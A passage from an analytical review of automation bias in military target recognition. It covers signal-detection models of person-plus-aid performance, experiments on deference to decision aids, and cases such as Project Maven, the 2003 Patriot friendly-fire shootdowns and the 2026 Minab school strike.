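All nine negative effects came from two studies by Dixon and Wickens's group, the drone flights and the gauge task described earlier. Of the eleven comparisons involving aids less than 70% reliable, eight came from the same two studies, and the other three showed a benefit or almost no effect. Rein and colleagues note that without this group's results there would be no crossover point to estimate. The evidence that a poor aid is worse than no aid therefore comes mostly from people watching gauges while busy with something else.

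### Why the break-even point moves

Suppose an aid is right in a share r of cases. When it is right, it raises people's accuracy by g, and when it is wrong, it lowers their accuracy by h. It improves accuracy overall when

r > h / (g + h)

A reliability threshold of 70% is correct only if a wrong cue lowers accuracy about 2.3 times as much as a correct cue raises it. In the headset experiment with 48 block objects, students were right 65% of the time without help, 89% with a correct arrow and 13% with a wrong one, which puts the break-even reliability at about 68%. This estimate is rough because the arrow was wrong only when the target was missing. In the experiment with a real detector, people were right about 90% of the time without help, so a correct cue could help them only a little, while a wrong one could hurt them a lot. The break-even reliability in that experiment was between 87%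 and 89%, about the same as the detector's own reliability.

The kind of error an aid makes also matters. Monfort and colleagues' miss-prone aid never made people miss more tanks than they did unaided, even at 25% reliability.

Overall reliability is a poor guide when targets are rare. In an experiment by Hitchcock and colleagues that Rein and colleagues include, one aid was 95% reliable but caught only 40% of the targets, though people still did better with it than without it.

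The FAA wanted a threshold for software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are on conflicting paths. The software was well above 72% reliable if Rein and colleagues counted every pair of aircraft for which it correctly gave no warning, and below 39% if they counted none of those pairs. Whether it passed the test could therefore depend on which of those pairs they counted.

### The best a person and an aid can do together

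Another approach is to calculate how well a person and an aid could do if the person combined both sources of evidence perfectly, and then see how far people fall short. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the formula for two detectors whose errors are independent:

best joint d' = √[(person's d')² + (aid's d')²]

If the person's d' is 1.5 and the aid's is 2.0, the best joint d' is √(2.25 + 4), or 2.5. For an unbiased observer who sees equal numbers of targets and non-targets, these values correspond to 77% correct for the person, 84% for the aid and 89% for the two together.

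To reach a joint d' of 2.5, the person has to know how strong the aid's evidence is on each image, multiply each source's evidence by its d', and add the two. The average totals for targets and non-targets then differ by 1.5 × 1.5 + 2.0 × 2.0 = 6.25. The standard deviation of the total is √(1.5² + 2.0²) = 2.5, so the joint d' is 6.25 / 2.5 = 2.5. The exact weights hardly matter, since equal weights would give a joint d' of 2.47.

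An aid that shows only a box or no box doesn't show how strong its evidence is. Meyer and Kuchar estimate the best result with such an aid by subtracting 0.3 times the product of the two d' values under the square root. In the example, this gives a d' of about 2.3, or 87% correct. The benefit is greatest when the person and the aid are about equally good. If both have a d' of 1.0, they can reach 1.3 together, but a person with a d' of 1.0 and an aid with a d' of 2.0 can reach only 2.06.

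Meyer and Kuchar warn that even these gains are probably too optimistic, because people and aids often work from related information. If ρ is the correlation between the two sources' random errors, the best joint result becomes

(joint d')² = (a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²)

where a and b are the two separate d' values. With 1.5 and 2.0:

| Correlation | Best joint d' | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 89% |
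| 0.25 | 2.25 | 87% |
| 0.50 | 2.08 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 84% |

At a correlation of 0.75, the person adds nothing to what the aid could do alone. An operator and a detector that examine the same pixels will tend to make the same mistakes in fog or on a good decoy, so an aid that uses a different sensor may be more useful than a more accurate one. An independent aid with a d' of 1.5 would bring this person to 2.12, slightly better than the person would do with the 2.0 aid at a correlation of 0.5.

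### How close people come

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people's results with those of seven ways of combining two judgements. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or orange, 100 times alone and 100 times with an aid. The aid had a d' of 3 and was right 93% of the time, and participants knew this percentage. They learned after every image whether their answer was right.

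People were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. They would have been right even more often if they had always copied the aid's answer.

The table's middle column applies each strategy to the example of 1.5 and 2.0, and the last column shows how far each strategy's predicted d' was above or below what Bartlett and McCarley's participants achieved.

| Strategy | Joint d' in the example | Prediction minus actual d' |
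|---|---|---|
| Add both sources' evidence with the best weights | 2.50 | +1.00 |
| Add them with equal weights | 2.47 | +0.92 |
| Adjust one's criterion ideally to the aid's yes or no | 2.3 | +0.69 |
| Say "target" if either does | 2.19 | +0.46 |
| Let the better of the two decide | 2.00 | +0.29 |
| Defer to the aid as often as it is right | 1.91 | +0.11 |
| Settle disagreements by tossing a coin | 1.74 | −0.27 |

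People did only slightly better than if they had tossed a coin whenever they disagreed with the aid. The last two strategies are poor because they ignore who is more likely to be right on each image. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) argues more generally that people who can't tell when they or the aid are likely to be wrong do better to routinely accept or routinely ignore the advice than to weigh it case by case.

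In two of the experiments, the aid gave a rating of its evidence with each answer, which could have helped participants tell when it might be wrong. Given how Bartlett and McCarley generated these ratings, about half should have been above 1.5. Answers with those higher ratings should have been right 99.7% of the time, and the others about 87% of the time. Participants could therefore have accepted every answer rated above 1.5 and made almost no mistakes on about half the images. But the aid raised d' by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments with ratings and by 0.55 in the one without, so participants seem to have ignored the ratings. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that they did this to save effort. Graded marks on an image, like those in the search experiments described earlier, may work better because a brighter mark takes no effort to read and shows where to look first.

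A strategy of deferring to the aid as often as it is right best predicted people's sensitivity, but they probably weren't using it, because their answers matched the aid's much less often than it requires. One explanation is that people moved their criterion in the right direction after each cue, but only about half as far as they should have. Another is that each person deferred to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, and that this share varied widely between people. Both explanations fitted the data equally well. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the first because they find it more plausible that people have a tendency in common than that they don't. Checking whether people overrule the aid more often when the image is clear would be a better test, because only the first explanation predicts that they do.

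People's use of an aid also seems to vary too little with its quality. A later experiment, *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021), tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. Only the two better aids improved people's discrimination, but people came closest to the best possible result with the 60% aid, because a poor aid should have little influence on their decisions. For an unbiased aid with reliability r, the best shift in criterion is proportional to ln[r/(1 − r)], which is 0.4 at 60%, 1.7 at 85% and 3.2 at 96%. A small shift is therefore about right for the 60% aid but far too small for the 96% aid.

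Meyer and Kuchar's review of earlier experiments also found that people gave good aids too little weight and kept responding to warnings unrelated to the system's true state. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* found that people also used aids inefficiently when searching images of luggage. The problem may be partly specific to machines, since McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than people and aids did.

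### Following too many wrong cues and still using the aid too little

A person can follow many wrong cues and still depend on the aid too little, so underuse does not necessarily contradict the headset experiments, in which people followed most of the wrong arrows. In the example of 1.5 and 2.0, suppose the aid answers "target" or "no target" for every image, and its errors are independent of the person's. It is right on 84 images out of 100.

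| How far the person's criterion moves | Wrong answers by the aid that the person follows | Right answers that the person rejects | Images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 23% | 23% | 77% |
| Half the best distance | 42% | 10% | 85% |
| The best distance | 64% | 3% | 87% |
| Always follows the aid | 100% | 0% | 84% |

A person who moves halfway makes the aid's mistakes nearly twice as often as they would alone, so an experiment on automation bias would find a clear effect. They would still be right more often if they followed the aid more. By moving the full distance, they would accept three or four more of the aid's wrong answers per 100 images but reject five or six fewer of its right ones.

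The best policy here assumes that all errors are equally serious, which they are not when a wrong cue could lead to friendly fire. Better evidence would help however the errors are weighted. If a sharper image raised the person's own d' from 1.5 to 2.0, a person using the best policy would accept 43% of the aid's wrong answers instead of 64%, and would still reject only 3% of the right ones.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences* describes how people can depend too little on some aids and too much on others. People improve when they use an aid that is better than they are, but they do worse than if they always followed it. If an aid is less than about 75% reliable, they may keep depending on it when they would do better to ignore it.

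### Advice that informs a decision and advice that triggers it

Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated decision aids*, used response times to study how an aid's advice enters a person's decision, which counts of right and wrong answers don't show. Participants judged whether aircraft were on conflicting paths, either alone or with an aid that was 75% or 95% reliable. Compared with working alone, they were more accurate when the aid was right and less accurate when it was wrong. When they answered correctly despite wrong advice, they took longer than for comparable answers without an aid.

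Strickland and colleagues fitted a model in which evidence for each possible answer builds up until one total reaches a threshold and triggers the response. Suppose the threshold is 100 units and the display adds 40 units per second to the total for "conflict" and 20 to the total for "no conflict". The person correctly answers "conflict" after 2.5 seconds. If wrong advice adds another 30 units per second to "no conflict", that total reaches the threshold first, after 2 seconds. Here the advice adds to a total directly, as evidence from the display does. An aid that acts only as an advisor affects how the person processes the display but does not add directly to either total.

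In the fitted model, people appeared to use the 75% aid mainly as an advisor, while the 95% aid's advice directly influenced their decisions. This direct influence was stronger in people who trusted the aid more. Trust may affect behaviour partly in this way, though the correlation doesn't show that trust came first. The researchers inferred this process from answers and response times, so another model might explain the same data differently.

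The finding is compatible with Bartlett and McCarley's, because advice can push people directly towards an answer even if they give it less weight than is warranted for a 95% reliable aid. It also suggests that people may be least likely to check advice when it comes from a very reliable aid.

### Does more helpful automation do more harm when it fails?

Wickens and several colleagues have made the related claim that automation which does more of a task helps more while it works and leaves people worse off when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. For target recognition, a higher degree of automation might mean a label instead of a box, or advice to fire instead of a label.

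In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Higher degrees went with better performance while the automation worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51) and worse performance after it failed (−0.34), although only nine experiments measured performance after a failure. The correlation after failures was much stronger (−0.90) when automation that analysed information was compared with automation that also chose an action, but that figure comes from only two experiments, both by Manzey's group.

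In this analysis, performance after a failure meant how well people did the task by hand once the automation had stopped working. The equivalent failure for a target aid is the boxes disappearing, not a box appearing on the wrong truck. Onnasch and colleagues counted errors from following wrong advice as a loss of situation awareness, or knowledge of what is currently happening. The evidence on situation awareness was weaker, with an average correlation of −0.29, and six of the 11 experiments showed no effect or the opposite one.

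Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that such results apply to complex workplaces. In an earlier exchange, they argued that complex systems behave too unpredictably for researchers to deduce people's performance from laboratory data. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports their later test of the lumberjack effect with professional operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. The operators ran test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. When a valve failed to close, they coped no worse with more support, and their measured situation awareness improved.

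Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, proponents of the lumberjack effect, replied in the same journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They point out that the valve failed but the computer support did not. This seems a decisive objection to treating the experiment as a refutation, because a working aid may well help people handle a fault elsewhere. The experiment also did not measure routine performance. Its test of situation awareness had operators say which plant readings were important, which they could do without knowing the current values. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of touch when they had more support.

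Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the 2014 analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they say it is an open question whether the effect matters there. A fair test for target recognition would give experienced operators boxes, labels or advice to fire, with an aid that fails to cue the target on some trials and marks the wrong object on others.

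## Lethal-decision experiments, field tests and accidents

Laboratory participants lose at most a small reward for accepting a wrong cue, an error that could lead a soldier to kill a friend or a civilian. In two large experiments, researchers tried to approximate the soldier's decision by giving civilians a story in which lives depended on their answers.

### Random advice about a drone strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 558 people to imagine directing an armed drone and reminded them that errors could mean the suffering and death of children. In each of 12 trials, eight grey photographs appeared for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, rated their confidence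 and heard a robot's opinion. They then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

The robot introduced itself as fallible, but its advice was random. It disagreed with half of the first answers, whether they were right or wrong, and participants never learned the truth.

| | University laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
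| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Over all trials, accuracy fell from 72% to about 63% in the laboratory and from 65% to about 53% online.

People had some sense of when they were right. The laboratory figures imply that they reversed about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their incorrect ones. Holbrook and colleagues report the same tendency online, but the online percentages don't fit it. If people had reversed correct and incorrect answers equally often, they would have ended with about 45% correct, more than the 41.3% in the paper.

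Holbrook and colleagues call this behaviour overtrust, but participants could hardly have known that the advice deserved no trust. The photographs contained no evidence of who was in them, so participants could check the advice only against their memory of a symbol. The robot agreed with a typical laboratory participant on about six trials out of 12. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have agreed on about eight, and chance could easily produce that difference.

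If the robot had been right 90% of the time, the same pattern of reversals would have raised accuracy from 72% to about 86%, and always following the robot would have raised it to 90%. The experiment shows that people defer to a machine before they have any evidence of how good it is. Online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. This matters for a new aid because its users have not yet seen how well it performs.

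The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 68% of their answers when a humanoid robot disagreed and 65% when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. Deference may be weaker on moral questions, since participants in the field study *Robots in the moral loop* often doubted that a machine could understand right and wrong.

### Friend or enemy aircraft in nine countries

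In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using features such as its tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten test rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some features partly or completely hidden. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave advice that was right half the time, and participants could change their answers.

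They changed 23% of the answers on which they received advice. This figure includes rounds in which the advice agreed with them. If they changed answers only when the advice disagreed, they did so in about 46% of disagreements, somewhat less often than Holbrook's participants.

Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into an index of experience with AI. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% near the middle, and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. In their view, novices avoid the algorithm, people with some experience rely on it too much, and experts use it about as much as they should.

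A lower rate of switching does not by itself mean better judgement. A result in the paper's appendix supports the theory more directly. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as experience with AI increased. But few people scored near the top of the index, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on its 0-to-1 scale, so the estimates for experts are less certain than those for everyone else.

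More seriously, most participants could barely do the task. During practice, with no time limit and nothing hidden, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, or 53%, when guessing would have given 50%. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, and should take it if the adviser seems likely to do better than chance, so much of the switching was probably reasonable. It was also harmless on average, because a guess is right half of the time whether or not random advice changes it.

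Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. In the easier test rounds with wrong advice from an algorithm, cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following the advice, compared with 18% for civilians.

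Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, but they could not assign people to West Point at random. The civilians took part in 2022, three years before the cadets, and the cadets may have tried harder. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference, although five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice on about 45% of all trials. If half of the advice was correct, that is about nine in ten of the trials with correct advice, so most of these "rejections" must have come from people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. The figure is therefore unlikely to reflect a large and persistent distrust of algorithms.

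### What pretend stakes can show

Neither experiment compared a lethal story with a harmless one, so neither can show how stakes affect people's use of advice. Holbrook's participants did take some notice of the story, since they were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", as people should be if killing a civilian is the worse mistake. But people may also act like careful commanders because they know researchers are watching.

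Real consequences could change behaviour in either direction. An operator who will have to live with a death may look again, or may welcome being able to put some of the blame on a machine. Time and danger also matter, because Holbrook's participants could always withdraw without consequences for anyone, whereas a soldier who holds fire may leave an attacker free to shoot. Real operators can also ask for another image, call a colleague or wait, which the experiments did not allow.

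Experiments with pretend stakes are therefore most useful for comparing conditions within the same experiment, such as a humanoid robot and a text box. They also show that people defer to an unknown machine even after a reminder about dead children. They can't measure how often soldiers would follow wrong cues. The experiments with military participants described earlier used more realistic tasks, but their stakes were also pretend.

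### Project Maven from Somalia to Iran

The best-known imagery aid in military use comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. In an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment, the journalist Katrina Manson says its early software picked out objects on a digital screen. The team sent it to Somalia that year to mark objects in drone video. Special operators there found it useless and disconnected it, according to a review of Manson's book in Lawfare. They may well have been right, but judging that would require figures on the software's accuracy in Somalia.

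Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures from 2024 that Air Force Times attributes to a Bloomberg report. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures measure Maven and analysts separately, so they don't show how accurate analysts are when they use Maven, how many wrong marks they accept or how many unmarked targets they overlook.

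An aid that is right 60% of the time may still help an analyst who is right 84% of the time, because 60% is far better than guessing when there are many possible answers, as with the ship labels. Software can also scan video that no analyst has time to watch.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 case in which the software found something that people had missed. During the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle nearby, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor says they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

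If the survivor's account is right, the software correctly marked a vehicle, and the error was in judging its occupants to be a threat. The commander may have treated the mark as a sign of hostility, or may have thought that any vehicle approaching the raid was dangerous. In the second case, a human lookout's report would have had the same result. It isn't clear from the public account which of these happened.

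Shabibi also reports that civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia increased after Maven arrived, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. These findings fairly challenge claims that AI makes strikes more precise, but they are weak evidence that Maven caused the increase, because the list of strikes that used it is classified and other aspects of the campaign may have changed. A causal link is even harder to establish because the special operators chose to disconnect the software.

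### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Official inquiries have examined two older accidents in more detail. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. Patriot classifies objects from radar data, so these were not errors of image recognition.

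The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the Patriot missile defense system ran largely automatically and that operators were "trained to trust the system's software". This suited heavy missile attacks, which would leave operators no time to decide. But in 30 days Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

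The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18% of engagements, which matches two aircraft out of eleven engagements. Patriot was therefore right in 82% of its engagements, which would be respectable in most of the experiments described earlier. It shot down only one friendly aircraft per 20,000 or so sorties. The Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even an error rate of one in a million would have produced accidents.

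The operators had little to check the classification against. The Board found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in training exercises, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with weak links to other units. The Register (2004) reported that British investigators also noted that the Tornado's identification system had failed and that US troops lacked equipment that could have helped them. In the earlier inequality for when checking is worthwhile, the loss from an error was enormous, but a check was unlikely to expose one.

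Training made this worse. An Army briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), concluded that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' skill at keeping track of aircraft. Operators trusted the software partly as a matter of Army policy, so the accidents are poor evidence that individuals develop such a bias on their own. The Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

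### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles struck a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported in March that an early US assessment pointed to an American missile.

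By then, US forces were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that not only marks objects in images but also combines many kinds of data and helps plan strikes. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the system included Anthropic's language model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

Accounts of what went wrong differ in emphasis:

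| Source | Reported cause |
|---|---|
| Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review | Maven recommended the site; old intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI contributed |
| Los Angeles Times | Nobody acted on an analyst's earlier note about changes at the site, and systems did not share data |
| Semafor's sources | People and outdated information were to blame, not AI |

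The table's first row is based on EconoTimes and Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). The second row is based on The Decoder.

These accounts are compatible. If old records listed the site as military, Maven could have recommended it for that reason, and a reviewer who consulted the same records would have found nothing wrong. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes a similar point about reviewers. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but people who didn't compare them with older images had little reason for doubt.

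The military has not made public the facts needed to determine whether this was automation bias, including whether the site was already on a target list before Maven recommended it, which images the reviewer had, how long the review took, and whether anyone questioned the recommendation. It would be automation bias if the reviewer skipped a current image because Maven had proposed the site, but not if the reviewer checked everything available and it was all out of date. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes that a person made the final decision, which is possible in either case.

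The inquiry was still unpublished in late October. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that US Central Command has held it since. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported in September that Central Command had meanwhile tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. A second AI would repeat the error if it read the same old records, but could catch it by comparing old and new satellite images.

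### Why laboratory figures may not carry over

Enemies and friends were about equally common in the experiments by Holbrook and by Horowitz and Kahn, but Patriot crews had thousands of friendly flights for every missile. When targets are rare, a larger share of marks are wrong, as in the example of 1,000 patches. An estimate of the number of people harmed in the field could therefore be far too low if it is based on how often people follow wrong cues in the laboratory.

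Adding reviewers could reduce the harm. If each reviewer catches 60% of wrong marks, three who work from different evidence would let about 6% through, but three who share the same outdated file might let through all 40% that the first one missed. Most experiments test one person working alone, so they don't show how much protection independent reviewers offer or how much false assurance results when several reviewers approve the same mistake.

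Time pressure also differs, though public figures make it hard to judge by how much. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before. Kahn and colleagues cite a US Army corps that used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. If 20 people each worked 12 hours, they would have about 14 person-minutes for each of 1,000 targets. That is much longer than the 7 or 10 seconds in the aircraft experiment, but short for establishing what a building is used for. Planners may also have reviewed many of the first day's targets long in advance. Former officials quoted in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) think that the systems mostly worked as programmed and that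 people may be unable to keep up.

Participants in most experiments use an aid for an hour or two, while operators may use one for years. Long practice can teach operators where the aid fails, but only if they find out when it was wrong. After a strike, operators may learn the truth late or never. In Barisha, the survivor and the military still disagreed years later. Holbrook's experiment is realistic in this respect because its participants got no feedback.

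Experimenters usually distribute an aid's errors at random, but real detectors' errors occur in clusters. According to a review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy*, models had a 70% success rate in Afghanistan but 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against dusty ground. Snow in Ukraine and tanks without turrets also caused problems. An operator who moves with the software from one theatre to another brings trust based on its performance in the first.

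The Beta model of trust described earlier shows how slowly that trust could fade. If an operator starts with trust at 80%, 900 correct cues in a row raise it to 99.8%. Ten wrong cues in a row would then lower it only to 98.7%, although the software may by then be failing on nearly everything. The trust experiments found that people react more strongly to failures than in the model, but they have to notice the failures first. An operator who knows that the terrain or season has changed should mostly disregard the old record, as after a software update.
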